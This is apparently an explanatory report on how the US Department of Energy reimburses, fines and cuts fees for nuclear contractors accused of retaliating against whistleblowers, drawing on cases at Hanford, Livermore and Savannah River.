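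Three weeks after Busche's dismissal, Senator Claire McCaskill questioned DOE, URS and Bechtel at a hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site*, 2014). She pointed out that the plant contract listed Busche among its key personnel, whom the companies could not dismiss without DOE's approval. Matt Moury, a DOE safety official, said Bechtel had notified DOE that it was adding two people to the list and removing one, but that no one had asked DOE to approve the dismissal and DOE had not approved it.

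McCaskill asked how much DOE had advanced the companies for legal costs, and Moury did not know. She suggested that a contractor that dismisses key personnel without telling DOE should pay for the resulting lawsuit itself. Moury called this "an interesting concept" and said he wanted more time to consider it. He also said DOE presumed that an employee's claim alone did not make a contractor liable. McCaskill said taxpayers had to cover the costs if a contractor settled without admitting wrongdoing. Moury corrected her, saying the contracting officer could allow all, some or none of them.

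By June 2014, DOE had reimbursed URS $3 million and Bechtel $500,000 for legal expenses related to the two employees, according to a letter from McCaskill to the Secretary of Energy, which the Associated Press' *APNewsBreak* reported. McCaskill asked how the contracting officer had decided that the spending was allowable and reasonable. DOE correctly replied in public that the rules let it reimburse legal costs provisionally, case by case, but it did not explain how the officer had reached that decision.

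Bechtel's $500,000 is separate from the $500,000 it lost in *Bechtel National v. United States*, which concerned two other employees. Most of the $3 million probably went toward the Tamosaitis dispute, since it was already nearly four years old and URS had dismissed Busche only four months earlier.

The Senate inquiry also cost URS $660,203.50, the company told the subcommittee (Nartker, 2014, *DOE Says URS Plans to Seek Cost of Exec. Testimony*). DOE expected URS to seek reimbursement and thought the cost appeared allowable, since federal rules cover factual presentations to Congress about a contract. DOE had not received a request by mid-July, and Bechtel had no plans to make one. Tamosaitis and Busche traveled to the hearing at their own expense, according to Carpenter, who by then ran Hanford Challenge. They did not testify, though McCaskill had heard from them beforehand.

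Any DOE payment would come through URS's general and administrative rates, which spread a company's overhead across its work, so it would probably not appear in any account of what the two whistleblowers' cases cost.

Tamosaitis settled with URS for $4.1 million in August 2015, almost a year before his trial date, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). AECOM, which had bought URS, said that it "strongly disagrees that it retaliated against him" and that it had settled to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit. A court had dismissed his separate suit against Bechtel, which also denied retaliation.

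AECOM did not say whether it would bear the $4.1 million itself, and it is unclear whether DOE paid any of it. No judge had ruled that URS retaliated, and DOE's 2016 test for settlements was still a year away, so under the cost rules a contracting officer could have approved all, some or none of the cost after weighing the facts. Insurance may also have covered part of it. The Inspector General's 2016 audit does not settle the question because its payment figures stop at fiscal 2013.

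The public total for Busche's case runs only through June 2014, when her lawsuit was still pending. The Inspector General's inquiry into her dismissal was blocked, so the contracting officer had no finding from it to use in deciding who should pay for her case.

ExchangeMonitor also reported a much smaller Hanford claim. Labor Department investigators found that Walter Ford's whistleblowing had contributed to Bechtel's decision to lay him off from the treatment plant in 2011. Their preliminary order required Bechtel to pay $25,000 plus up to about four and a half months of back pay at $4,588.50 a month, or not much more than $45,000 in total. Bechtel disagreed with the finding, and both sides had 30 days to ask for a hearing.

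Ford's case shows the same gap in the 2005 law as Lappa's. If Bechtel had accepted the investigators' order, no judge would have ruled on the claim, and the law would not have barred DOE from paying the company's lawyers.

### The $24 million at Livermore

In February 2018, McCaskill and Senator Ron Wyden said in a letter to Energy Secretary Rick Perry that NNSA had reimbursed Lawrence Livermore National Security, the group of companies and universities that runs the laboratory, more than $24 million for whistleblower-related lawsuits. They asked Perry to explain the payments by March 20.

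The two press accounts disagree on the number of suits. ExchangeMonitor's *Senators Demand Answers About NNSA Footing Legal Bills for Contractor Whistleblower Cases* (2018) counted six, several of them ongoing. The Hill's *Senators say DOE may have reimbursed contractor for fighting whistleblower claims* counted eight, four of them ongoing, and said the money had gone to outside law firms. Both said the records came from a whistleblower, who was in litigation at the time, according to The Hill. Neither outlet had a response from DOE when it published.

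The $24 million averages about $4 million per suit if there were six suits, or $3 million if there were eight. Either figure is several times the average of about $600,000 for the whistleblower settlements in the Inspector General's 2016 audit. One or two suits with many plaintiffs could explain the difference. Neither account described what the employees had reported, what happened to them or how much each suit cost, so it is unclear how much of the $24 million involved retaliation for a protected disclosure.

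A spokesperson for the contractor described the cases to ExchangeMonitor as "employment cases, not whistleblower cases," and said many had been settled or dismissed. The spokesperson added that DOE and NNSA had reviewed the settlements and found the costs reasonable and allowable.

The contractor may be right about some of the suits, but the two categories overlap, since an employee can claim in one lawsuit that a company discriminated against her and punished her for complaining. The Hill overstated the rules when it reported that they generally prohibit reimbursement. The senators' concern is strongest for suits that ended in a ruling of retaliation or in a settlement of a well-founded claim.

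Calling the settled Livermore suits employment cases would not necessarily help the contractor. If they were about discrimination, NNSA should have applied the *Tecom* test, which is stricter than the test for ordinary whistleblower settlements. The contractor did not say which test NNSA had used.

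## Civil penalties for retaliation

DOE can fine a contractor that punishes an employee for raising a nuclear or worker safety concern, and a fine would offset some of the public money spent on the contractor's defense. DOE has rarely used this power. The public record since the mid-1990s shows three proposed fines for retaliation, in 2005, 2008 and 2017, totaling $416,250. DOE provisionally paid Bechtel more than that for its lawyers in two Hanford cases.

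### Whom DOE can fine, and how much

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government covers its nuclear contractors' liability to the public for accidents. Congress amended the law in 1988 to let DOE fine these contractors, along with their subcontractors and suppliers, for breaking any DOE rule "related to nuclear safety." DOE issued its procedure for these fines, Part 820 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 1993. In 2002 Congress added fines for worker safety violations, which DOE handles under Part 851, a rule that took effect in 2007.

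The maximum penalty is $262,614 for a nuclear safety violation and $121,876 for a worker safety violation, according to the Department of Energy's *Civil Penalty Tables* (2025). Congress originally set the limits at $100,000 and $70,000, and the department adjusts them for inflation each year. The current figures date from December 27, 2024, but probably still apply. A government shutdown left a gap in the price data, so agencies received no inflation multiplier for 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The commission can fine the companies it regulates up to $372,240 per violation per day.

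A single case can cost a contractor more than DOE's maximum penalty, because DOE can count each day of a continuing violation separately. It can also cost much less. Under the enforcement policy in the eCFR's text of Part 820, the starting penalty is the full maximum for a Severity Level I violation, half for Level II and a tenth for Level III. DOE may then subtract up to half of the starting amount if the contractor promptly reported the violation, and up to half for thorough corrective action. It may add up to half for a poor response.

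The cap is lower for nonprofit operators. Under any contract made on or after August 8, 2005, a nonprofit's total nuclear safety penalties cannot exceed the fee DOE paid it in the fiscal year of the violation, so a nonprofit that earned no fee would owe nothing. Under older contracts, nonprofit universities and several named operators pay no penalty at all, though DOE can still issue them a notice of violation. The University of California had this exemption at Livermore and Los Alamos. Livermore's current operator includes private companies that share in its earnings, so it probably does not count as a nonprofit. Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks corporate penalties, lists a $365,000 nuclear safety penalty against that operator in 2014.

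### From a ruling to a fine

The Office of Enforcement can subpoena documents and take sworn testimony, and it normally holds a private conference with the contractor before it acts. If it has reason to believe the contractor broke a rule, it issues a preliminary notice of violation with any proposed penalty. The contractor has 30 days to reply. The office can then drop the matter or issue a final notice. A contractor that still objects to a penalty can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge or go to federal court. The two sides can settle at any point through a consent order, which need not include an admission. At NNSA sites, the NNSA administrator signs the notices after considering the office's recommendation.

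DOE added extra steps for retaliation cases in its *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2016). The office cannot act until 180 days after the alleged retaliation, when the deadlines for a Part 708 claim and a Labor Department complaint have passed. If the employee brings a claim, the office must stop until 60 days after a final decision, including any appeals. In the meantime, it may not issue even a subpoena or a warning letter about the retaliation.

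If the final decision goes in the employee's favor, the office considers whether the case concerned nuclear safety and whether to impose a penalty. If the decision is that the contractor did not retaliate, the office generally takes no action unless significant new information emerges. It may also act after a judge dismisses a claim on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without deciding whether the contractor retaliated.

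Suppose the ventilation tests in Ruth Keller's case count as a nuclear safety matter. If the judge ruled for her on schedule and the company lost an appeal, the office could not start investigating the retaliation until about mid-September of the following year, more than 15 months after her dismissal. It could investigate the missing tests at once, because the pause covers only the retaliation.

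DOE reasonably wanted to avoid investigating facts that a judge was already hearing, and the hearing gives the office sworn testimony to use. But a contractor can postpone a penalty by appealing, and in the meantime memories fade and documents can be lost. DOE's policy partly addresses this because the office considers how far the contractor cooperated in resolving the claim. It also considers how senior the managers involved were.

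In the Busche inquiry, DOE could have tried to subpoena the documents that Bechtel and URS withheld, but its officials told the Inspector General that they did not expect to succeed, according to GAO. Under the current rule, the pause would also have prevented the Office of Enforcement from issuing a subpoena over Busche's dismissal while her lawsuit was pending.

### The four known actions

By GAO's count, DOE used its enforcement power against retaliation three times in the 20 years to 2016. It issued two notices of violation and one enforcement letter, which warns a contractor about a concern but carries no penalty and does not count as formal enforcement. DOE issued a third notice in 2017.

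| DOE's action | Contractor and site | What the employee had done | What DOE relied on | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 2004 | Site operator, Savannah River | Raised safety issues | Contractor's own report | None |
| Notice, June 2005 | Safety and Ecology Corporation, Portsmouth (Ohio) | Stopped unsafe work and reported radiation safety lapses | Office of Hearings and Appeals ruling, upheld in federal court | $55,000 |
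| Notice, September 2008 | Bechtel National, Hanford | Raised nuclear safety concerns at the waste treatment plant | Office of Hearings and Appeals ruling | $41,250 |
| Notice, November 2017 | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, Savannah River | Raised worker safety concerns | Office of Hearings and Appeals ruling | $320,000 |

In the 2004 case, the contractor had dismissed an employee who raised safety issues. It reported the retaliation in October 2003 through DOE's Noncompliance Tracking System, a database where contractors voluntarily report their own violations. By then an internal investigation had confirmed the employee's complaint, and the contractor had reinstated the employee.

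The 2005 notice concerned Sue Rice Gossett, who worked at a former uranium enrichment plant. She had stopped work being done without the right radiation safety staff, reported a shipment that lacked release papers and reported that a worker had been contaminated. Her employer dismissed her. She filed her claim in January 2001 and won before a hearing officer in August 2002. The company appealed within DOE and lost, then lost again in federal court in October 2004. DOE issued its notice in June 2005, nearly four and a half years after she filed.

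The company asked for leniency and sent DOE evidence of its efforts to protect employees who raised concerns. According to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005), four of the six exhibits described sexual harassment training, and none showed that the company had adopted any procedure to prevent retaliation after the Gossett case. So DOE did not reduce the penalty, although the company had replaced its site manager. DOE also told the company to keep the cost of responding to the notice separate from its other costs, because federal law restricts reimbursement for such proceedings. A contractor therefore cannot count on DOE to pay for contesting a DOE fine as it does for fighting an employee's claim.

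The Department of Energy's *2005 Annual Report* describes this as the department's first notice of violation for retaliation under Part 708. The policy allowing such notices was 13 years old by then. In David Lappa's case at Livermore, Labor Department investigators had found retaliation over a plutonium safety inquiry, and the university had let the finding stand. The university was exempt from a fine, but DOE could have issued a notice without one.

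Bechtel's 2008 penalty followed safety problems that an employee had first raised in 2005. The Department of Energy (DOE) had already cited Bechtel over those problems in October 2007. The department's *DOE Cites Bechtel National Inc. for Price-Anderson Violations* (2008) does not name the employee, but the details match those of Curtis Hall, an instrumentation engineer who worked at the treatment plant for less than seven months in 2005. His claim against Bechtel is the subject of DOE's *Initial Agency Decision*.

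DOE lowered this penalty because Bechtel had set up programs to encourage employees to raise safety concerns and had trained its managers. The reduced penalty was exactly three-quarters of the Gossett penalty, which suggests that DOE started from the same $55,000 and took off a quarter. Two years later, Walter Tamosaitis lost his post at the same plant. One small fine was unlikely to prevent that, and the programs DOE credited do not seem to have prevented it either.

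The 2017 case was much more expensive. According to the Department of Energy, the hearings office had found that Savannah River Nuclear Solutions retaliated against an employee in 2015, and had ordered the company to compensate and reinstate the employee. The ruling came under Section 4712, the newer of DOE's two processes. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 21 No. 43* quoted DOE as calling the violation "particularly egregious" because senior managers took part.

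The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2017) treated the case as a worker safety violation under Part 851. The maximum penalty for one such violation was still only $100,535 in 2021, so DOE must have counted several days or several violations to reach $320,000. The case shows that DOE can impose a substantial penalty for retaliation when it chooses to.

The employee was probably the company's employee concerns manager, because the site, year and type of claim match a case GAO had reported. In that case, a Savannah River contractor dismissed its employee concerns manager in 2015, and she said it did so partly because she had cooperated with GAO's review.

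### The 2013 legal conclusion and the 2017 rule

In a May 1992 Federal Register notice, DOE first took the position that it could fine contractors for nuclear safety retaliation. It reasoned that any DOE regulation directly related to nuclear safety was an enforceable nuclear safety requirement, and it gave Part 708 as an example. It later stated a similar position in a policy statement attached to Part 820, and it issued the 2005 and 2008 notices on that basis.

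In 2013, while revising its enforcement guidance, DOE concluded that it did not have this authority after all. Officials told GAO that DOE could not enforce a policy statement until it had turned the statement into a regulation, with public notice and a chance to comment. DOE's authority in worker safety cases was not in doubt, because Part 851 was already a regulation.

GAO objected that the policy did not warn readers that DOE could not enforce it, and that DOE had not explained why the same policy was enforceable in 2005 and 2008 but not in 2013. The first objection is a little too strong, because the policy described itself as general guidance and "not a regulation." The second is harder to answer. Congress had authorized fines for breaking any DOE rule related to nuclear safety, and Part 708 was already a rule, so DOE had a reasonable argument for its original position. Its new position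 was more cautious, since a contractor could have contested a fine based on a policy statement.

DOE then left the gap open for years. It told GAO in August 2015 that it had begun work on a fix, but did not announce its plans until May 2016, more than a month after GAO asked it to check the facts in the draft report. It tentatively planned to propose a rule in December 2017. During this period, URS dismissed Donna Busche and settled with Tamosaitis. DOE believed it could not fine the company for retaliation over nuclear safety, even if either of them had won a ruling.

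DOE proposed the rule on August 12, 2016, soon after GAO published its report, and published the final version on December 27. The rule added the ban on retaliation in Part 708 to the list of enforceable nuclear safety requirements, "to the extent that subject activities concern nuclear safety."

One of the four commenters argued that fining a company after the Labor Department had ordered it to compensate the employee would punish it twice. DOE replied that compensation makes up for the employee's losses, whereas a fine is meant to hold the contractor accountable and deter it from retaliating again. Another commenter thought DOE should presume that no retaliation had occurred unless an employee filed a complaint. DOE disagreed, noting that employees may have many reasons for not complaining, and kept the power to investigate without a complaint.

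The rule took effect on January 26, 2017. Five days later, DOE suspended it until March 21 because the new administration had ordered agencies to delay recent regulations (Department of Energy, *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities*, 2017). The retaliation provisions have not changed since, according to the eCFR's text of August 6, 2026.

### Why so few cases reached the Office of Enforcement

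The Office of Enforcement told GAO that it could act on retaliation only after an authoritative finding, meaning a ruling by DOE's hearings office, the Labor Department or a court, or a report by the contractor itself.

Many claims end in a settlement, without a finding. Settlements often state that the company admits nothing and forbid the employee to discuss the facts. When URS settled with Tamosaitis, it admitted no wrongdoing and Tamosaitis agreed to withdraw his retaliation complaints. Enforcement officials said they often had no way of learning about alleged retaliation once the parties had settled. DOE's site officials did review the larger settlements, but to decide whether the costs were reasonable and allowable.

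The 2016 rule does not mention settlements. If a judge closes a claim because the parties settled, the Office of Enforcement could treat that as a procedural ending and investigate. A contractor could argue that a withdrawn claim is not one of the final decisions the rule lists. The list also does not include a contracting officer's judgment. Since August 2016, a contracting officer who refuses to reimburse a settlement may have concluded that the company more likely than not retaliated, but the rule does not require anyone to report that conclusion to the Office of Enforcement.

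The office also had not been looking for rulings made outside DOE, and no one was sending it any. Officials told GAO in 2015 that they had not routinely asked the Labor Department about its cases and did not know of any cases decided in state or federal court.

Contractors rarely reported themselves. The tracking system contained three reports of retaliation, all from Savannah River, and at least two of them began with concerns that employees had taken to the manager who lost her job in 2015. Other sites probably had cases to report too, and the three reports most likely all came from Savannah River because one manager there took the duty seriously. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often contractors retaliated.

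The NRC told GAO that it tracks allegations of retaliation at the plants it regulates because even an unproven allegation can make other workers reluctant to speak up. If a pattern concerns the NRC, it sends the company a public letter asking how the company will respond. DOE's enforcement letters could serve a similar purpose, but the 2016 rule bars the office from sending one about a pending retaliation claim.

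### Enforcement since 2017

After GAO's report, DOE adopted a quarterly review that addresses one of these gaps, the lack of information from outside DOE. According to GAO, the review covers complaints that workers file with the Labor Department under the Energy Reorganization Act and court decisions that staff find through an online legal research service. Staff must then assess each case for possible enforcement over both the retaliation and the safety problem behind it.

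This should help, particularly with Labor Department complaints, which the office can now see before the parties settle. The search of court decisions is probably less complete, because many lawsuits end without a written opinion. GAO closed its recommendation based on the procedure itself rather than on any cases it had produced.

The November 2017 notice appears to be the only enforcement action for retaliation from 2017 to 2026. It is listed in the Department of Energy's *Notices of Violation*, an archived page that runs to December 2020, and in Good Jobs First's penalty database as of May 2024. There is no sign of a later action, but the record after 2020 is less complete, and a penalty database would not include enforcement letters. The 2017 case, like those in 2005 and 2008, came from a ruling by the department's own hearings office, so there is no public example of the quarterly review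 leading to a fine.

DOE brought the 2017 case under Part 851, so it did not need the new nuclear safety rule. On the available evidence, DOE has never used that rule to fine anyone. In 2016, it wrote that it did not expect "any increase in enforcement activities" because there had been few proven cases.

The enforcement program is still active. On August 25, 2026, NNSA cited Savannah River Nuclear Solutions again, this time over an accident a year earlier in which a worker lost a thumb (*Preliminary Notice of Violation*, 2026). Accidents are easier to pursue than retaliation because everyone agrees that they happened and investigators do not have to wait for a judge to decide why.

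### Retaliation that DOE cannot fine

Congress let DOE impose these penalties to enforce safety, so they do not cover every disclosure that the law protects. Part 820 covers retaliation over nuclear safety. Part 851 requires contractors to let workers report job hazards and refuse work that poses an imminent risk of serious harm, without fear of reprisal. Neither covers an employee who reports fraud, wasted money or abuse of authority. David Carbaugh, the former Hanford accountant who said he lost his job for reporting inflated costs, would fall outside both.

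An employee like Carbaugh can still seek reinstatement and back pay under Part 708 or Section 4712, but neither provides for a civil penalty. DOE would have to rely on refusing to reimburse the contractor's legal costs or cutting its fee.

Some disclosures are hard to classify. If Keller's company billed DOE for ventilation tests that nobody ran, she reported both a safety problem and a possible fraud. The 2016 rule lets the Office of Enforcement investigate how the retaliation relates to nuclear safety, so it would not have to rely on her lawyer's description of the disclosure. An employee fired for reporting only the false bills would probably not qualify.

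DOE's power to fine contractors for nuclear safety retaliation also depends on Part 708, because the violation is breaking Part 708's ban on retaliation. If Part 708 lapsed under the proposal pending since May 2026, DOE would have no ban to enforce under Part 820, even if Part 820's retaliation provision remained in force. DOE could still use Part 851 when the retaliation concerned worker safety, as it did in 2017.

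## Fee reductions and other contract sanctions

Cutting a contractor's fee can cost it far more than a fine. The three fines DOE has proposed for retaliation total $416,250, while a large site contractor can earn tens of millions of dollars in fees. A contracting officer can also cut the fee for a safety failure without waiting for a judge to rule on an employee's claim. But officials at three major sites told GAO for its 2016 review that contracting officers generally did not penalize contractors over chilled work environments.

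### How DOE sets and cuts the fee

DOE normally divides the fee under a management and operating contract into a base amount and a performance amount that the contractor has to earn. For each evaluation period, usually a fiscal year, a plan sets out what DOE will measure. The contracting officer or another designated official then decides how much of the performance amount the contractor has earned. Award fee is the part that depends on an official's judgment of the work.

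If the plan covers how the contractor treats employees who raise concerns, officials can award a smaller fee if it retaliates against them. In 2014, NNSA asked its field offices for plans to sustain a good safety culture. It listed "contract incentives" among the tools they could use but left the choice to them.

DOE can also reduce the fee a contractor has otherwise earned. The standard clause for management and operating contracts, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), makes the fee depend on compliance with both environment, safety and health requirements and requirements for protecting classified information. If the contractor falls short on either, the contracting officer can cut the fee unilaterally, by an amount that depends on the severity of the failure.

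| Severity | Cut to the period's fee | Examples of safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | 26 to 100 percent | A violation that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker; no approved safety management system |
| Second degree | 11 to 26 percent | Failure to follow the approved safety management system; a breakdown of that system |
| Third degree | Up to 11 percent | Failure to correct documented problems; repeated violations that point to a wider breakdown |

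Retaliation can count as a failure under the clause, although it is not among the examples. The clause defines a failure as a violation of a safety law or regulation, a DOE directive or the contractor's own safety management system. Retaliation against an employee who reported a job hazard violates Part 851, so it fits that definition.

The degree of the failure is harder to settle. Suppose Ruth Keller's company has an approved safety management system that includes a promise that employees can report hazards without reprisal. Dismissing her for reporting the missing ventilation tests would violate that system, which is a second-degree failure. A more cautious contracting officer might call it third-degree, which has no minimum fee cut. If she had reported only false billing, the clause probably would not apply, and DOE would have to rely on the performance evaluation.

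Fee reductions can be large. In the fiscal 2021 accounts of Lawrence Livermore's operator, auditors questioned more than $63 million in fee that the operator had earned. A second-degree reduction to a fee of that size would cost the operator between $6.9 million and $16.4 million. DOE's largest proposed fine for retaliation, $320,000, is about 0.5 percent of that fee.

The contracting officer must consider mitigating factors, such as the contractor's control over the event, whether it identified the problem itself, and its overall safety record. It is unclear whether these factors can reduce a fee cut below the minimum for its degree. The control factor should rarely help a contractor accused of retaliation, since a company decides whom to dismiss.

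The clause also requires the contracting officer to make the fee cut as soon as practicable after the period ends, or after DOE learns of the failure. For worker safety violations, DOE's acquisition rules require the contracting officer to coordinate with the Office of Enforcement first. Even so, a fee cut could come much sooner than a fine, because the Office of Enforcement normally has to wait until the employee's case is over.

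Fees can also give contractors a reason to suppress safety concerns. Senator McCaskill said she suspected contractors of stifling dissent because safety warnings delay projects and put their bonuses at risk, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2016). DOE anticipated part of this problem in the clause, which provides that financial rewards for timeliness or low cost "shall never compromise" safety compliance.

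This version of the clause dates from December 2024. A similar clause in Part 952 of DOE's acquisition rules covers many other contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) issued replacement text for Parts 915 and 952 in June, so newer contracts may have different wording.

### Refusing to obey a ruling

If a contractor loses a Part 708 claim and refuses to comply with the final decision, the contracting officer may "disallow certain costs or terminate the contract for default" under 10 CFR 708.38(b) (FindLaw, *Implementation of final agency decision*). DOE repeats this power in its acquisition rule *903.970 Remedies*. The contractor can challenge the sanction through the disputes process in its contract.

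These sanctions punish a contractor for refusing to comply with a ruling against it, rather than for the retaliation itself. If Keller won and her company reinstated her and paid what it owed, the contracting officer would have no reason to use them.

These sanctions depend entirely on the contracting officer. In *Cornett v. DOE* (1998), a suit over an unpaid $300,000 award, a federal court held that DOE had no duty to enforce its own order. Under the current rule, refusing to comply still only "may result in" a sanction.

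Ending a contract to run a weapons plant over a $300,000 debt would probably disrupt DOE's work as much as the contractor's, so the threat is not very credible. Disallowing costs is more proportionate. For example, DOE could refuse to reimburse a sum equal to the unpaid award, although the regulation does not define "certain costs." But DOE would keep that money, and the employee would still be waiting for the contractor to pay.

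### What contracting officers did about chilled work environments

Surveys, as well as individual complaints, provided evidence that employees were afraid. DOE surveyed five nuclear weapons sites between 2012 and 2014. At four of them, roughly a third of employees disagreed that "management does not tolerate retaliation," the Center for Public Integrity reported. Contractors' own assessments were more favorable, but GAO found many of them flawed. Response rates were as low as about 5 percent, which contractor officials attributed partly to employees' worries about anonymity.

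Every DOE employee concerns manager whom GAO interviewed on the subject knew of contractors that had created a chilled work environment. These managers cannot penalize a contractor and can only pass what they learn to the contracting officer and other site officials. At the three sites GAO visited, officials said contracting officers generally sent the concerns back to the contractor.

Contracting officers told GAO that they could hold a contractor accountable if they had sufficient evidence, but DOE had not defined what would be sufficient. GAO did not count fee cuts, so its finding is based on officials' descriptions of their usual practice.

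One contracting officer said he had seen no evidence of a chilled work environment at his site, but a contractor official told GAO during the same visit that he had observed one in pockets of the organization. In October 2015, a small subcontractor at the site had told DOE's concerns office that the prime contractor was pressing to meet unrealistic construction milestones and putting schedule ahead of safety. A federal investigator confirmed the concern and recommended changes in a letter to the prime contractor. The subcontractor lost its contract the day after the letter arrived.

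According to a representative of the subcontractor, the company that had hired his firm told him that the prime contractor wanted the firm removed from the project and blacklisted from the site. This account is secondhand, but the timing is hard to explain as a coincidence. Two DOE officials thought the episode could add to what they called a chilled work environment. The subcontractor may also have had little legal protection, because Part 708 protects employees, not companies.

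At another site, a contracting officer said that DOE manages the contractor, not its employees, and relies on the contractor to fix a retaliation problem until it becomes a lawsuit. This is sensible in that DOE hires contractors so that it does not have to manage their staff, but cutting a contractor's fee is a way of managing the contractor. GAO pointed out that the officer's view contradicted DOE's safety policy, which makes contractors accountable for keeping their workplaces free of retaliation.

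DOE's concerns manager at that site described a contractor that had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of an employee's contacts with his office. The contractor then warned its staff at an all-hands meeting not to take concerns to that office. The number of concerns from its employees dropped substantially. The manager raised the matter with DOE's lawyers at the site but got no help. He later said of his own program, "if I had a concern, I would not use it."

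The third site was evidently Savannah River, where DOE told the contractor about the problem and continued to monitor it. After the contractor dismissed the manager of its own concerns program, DOE's office received many more complaints from the contractor's employees. Some said they no longer trusted the program to be objective, and one asked what the company would do to an ordinary employee if it had fired the manager.

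A chilled work environment therefore reduced complaints to DOE at one site and increased them at another. This makes it difficult to define sufficient evidence by the number of complaints, and a contracting officer who cut a fee on that basis alone could easily be wrong. But the whole workforce witnessed the warning at the all-hands meeting, so a contracting officer could have treated it as a failure without a new definition of sufficient evidence.

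### Sandra Black's case

The dismissed manager was Sandra Black, who ran the employee concerns program at Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, a consortium that includes Fluor and Honeywell. She told a press conference in July 2016 that one manager had pressed an investigator in her office to reclassify a substantiated complaint as unfounded, and that another had demanded the name of the "rat" in a whistleblower case. The company denied that her dismissal had anything to do with GAO and told the Center for Public Integrity that it was paying for its own defense.

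The company had fired Black in January 2015. DOE dismissed her Part 708 complaint, and she appealed that September, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Sandra Black* (2015). She also filed a Section 4712 claim, which the Inspector General investigated. She alleged that she had lost her job partly for reporting possible waste, fraud and violations of law, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712*. She was probably the only employee who had used the Section 4712 pilot at DOE when GAO published its report.

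In February 2017, DOE determined that the company had dismissed Black for cooperating with government investigators, according to the Associated Press (2017). The company had to rehire her and pay nearly $372,000 in back pay, benefits and damages. It said she would return on April 1 to her old job as manager of the concerns program.

Black won under the Section 4712 pilot, which DOE had added to the company's contract in October 2014, only three months before her dismissal. The contractor that ran the liquid waste facility at the same site had still not adopted the pilot when GAO reported, so an employee there could not have used it.

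In November 2017, DOE proposed a $320,000 fine, apparently for the same retaliation. The award and the fine total about $692,000. If the company's annual fee was above roughly $6.3 million, even the smallest second-degree cut would have cost it more than that. The formal ruling against the company and the involvement of senior managers, which DOE cited when it proposed the fine, would have been strong grounds for a fee cut. It is unclear whether DOE made one.

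The remedy also came late for other employees at the site. Black was out of her job for more than two years, and the employees who spoke to DOE's concerns manager had drawn conclusions from her case long before she returned.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks alleged as well as proven retaliation, and it acts without waiting for a ruling. NRC officials told GAO that they consider the number of allegations, how quickly they arrive, what they concern, and what inspectors notice about the work environment. If the NRC concludes that employees may not feel free to speak up, it sends a letter asking the company to assess its work environment and describe its plans to correct any problems.

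The NRC publishes these letters so that employees know it has raised the issue with management and is watching the response. At Savannah River, DOE also notified the contractor and kept monitoring, but employees would have had less reason to think anyone was acting on their complaints.

A letter like this does not accuse the company of breaking the law, so the NRC can send one on evidence that would be too weak to support a penalty. Such a letter would have suited the DOE sites, where officials had signs that employees were afraid but no ruling. GAO's account relies on NRC officials' descriptions of their process, so it does not establish that the letters make employees less afraid. The NRC also has less to lose by criticizing a company in public, because it doesn't own the plants or depend on them to finish its own projects. Unlike the NRC, DOE pays a fee to the companies it oversees, so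 it could send the same kind of letter and then cut the fee if the contractor did nothing.

### The 2018 policy and the assessments since

DOE responded to GAO's criticism in January 2018 with what it labeled a minor change to its *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011). The policy calls for a workplace where employees "feel free to raise safety concerns to management without fear of retaliation." GAO eventually accepted the revision, although the revised policy does not define a chilled work environment or specify when a contracting officer should cut a fee.

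The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Assessment of Safety Culture Sustainment Processes at U.S. Department of Energy Sites* (2020) found soon afterwards that the policy had not settled the matter. Between August 2018 and November 2019, assessors visited eight field offices and their contractors and interviewed 546 people. They found that DOE and contractor officials widely believed that safety culture was not an overarching contract requirement and that formal oversight was limited to what the contract required. Officials who believe this are unlikely to cut a fee over a climate of fear, even though the fee clause covers breaches of the contractor's safety management system.

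Some newer contracts address workplace culture directly. DOE put a safety culture clause in the Los Alamos contract it awarded in 2018, and in 2019 it asked bidders for a Hanford services contract to address the "adoption and continuous improvement" of organizational culture. The assessors praised the Hanford language, which gives officials a basis for judging the contractor. But the language is vague, so a contractor could dispute almost any attempt to cut its fee for falling short.

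Workers and managers across the sites told the assessors that they were willing to raise safety problems and generally believed current management would address those problems without reprisals. In the contractors' latest surveys, between 69 and 95 percent of employees felt free to raise a safety concern. These figures are probably too high. Most surveys had response rates of 50 to 60 percent, with the lowest rates where contractors ran the surveys themselves, and the assessors warned that employees who did not answer might have quite different views. Only two contractors reported why some employees feared retaliation.

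In reports issued in fiscal 2024 and 2025, the same office looked more closely at how contractors run these surveys. It assessed Black's employer in August 2023, according to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2023). It visited Sandia National Laboratories in February 2024 and Idaho National Laboratory that spring.

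DOE sets no specific requirements for how a contractor should promote or measure safety culture, according to the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation at the Y-12* (2024). The contractor at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had not assessed safety culture across the whole site for five years, although accepted practice is every two to three years. But it had acted on the recommendations of its last full assessment, surveyed its construction staff and hired an outside firm to help with a new assessment in 2025.

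DOE's field office at Y-12 had no designated safety culture lead more than four years after the 2020 report recommended that every field office appoint someone to monitor safety culture. Some of the office's planned assessments were supposed to include safety culture, but the office had not written any criteria for judging it. The assessors suggested fixing both problems, but their suggestions were not mandatory.

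The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments finished the last of these assessments in fiscal 2025, despite what its *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) describes as "significantly reduced federal staffing." The year's 18 enforcement outcomes included four preliminary notices of violation and ten enforcement letters. The office attributed the increase in enforcement to a rise in significant safety and security events. A chilled work environment rarely produces an event of that kind, and it makes workers less likely to report problems.

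## What contractors, officials and employees stand to gain or lose

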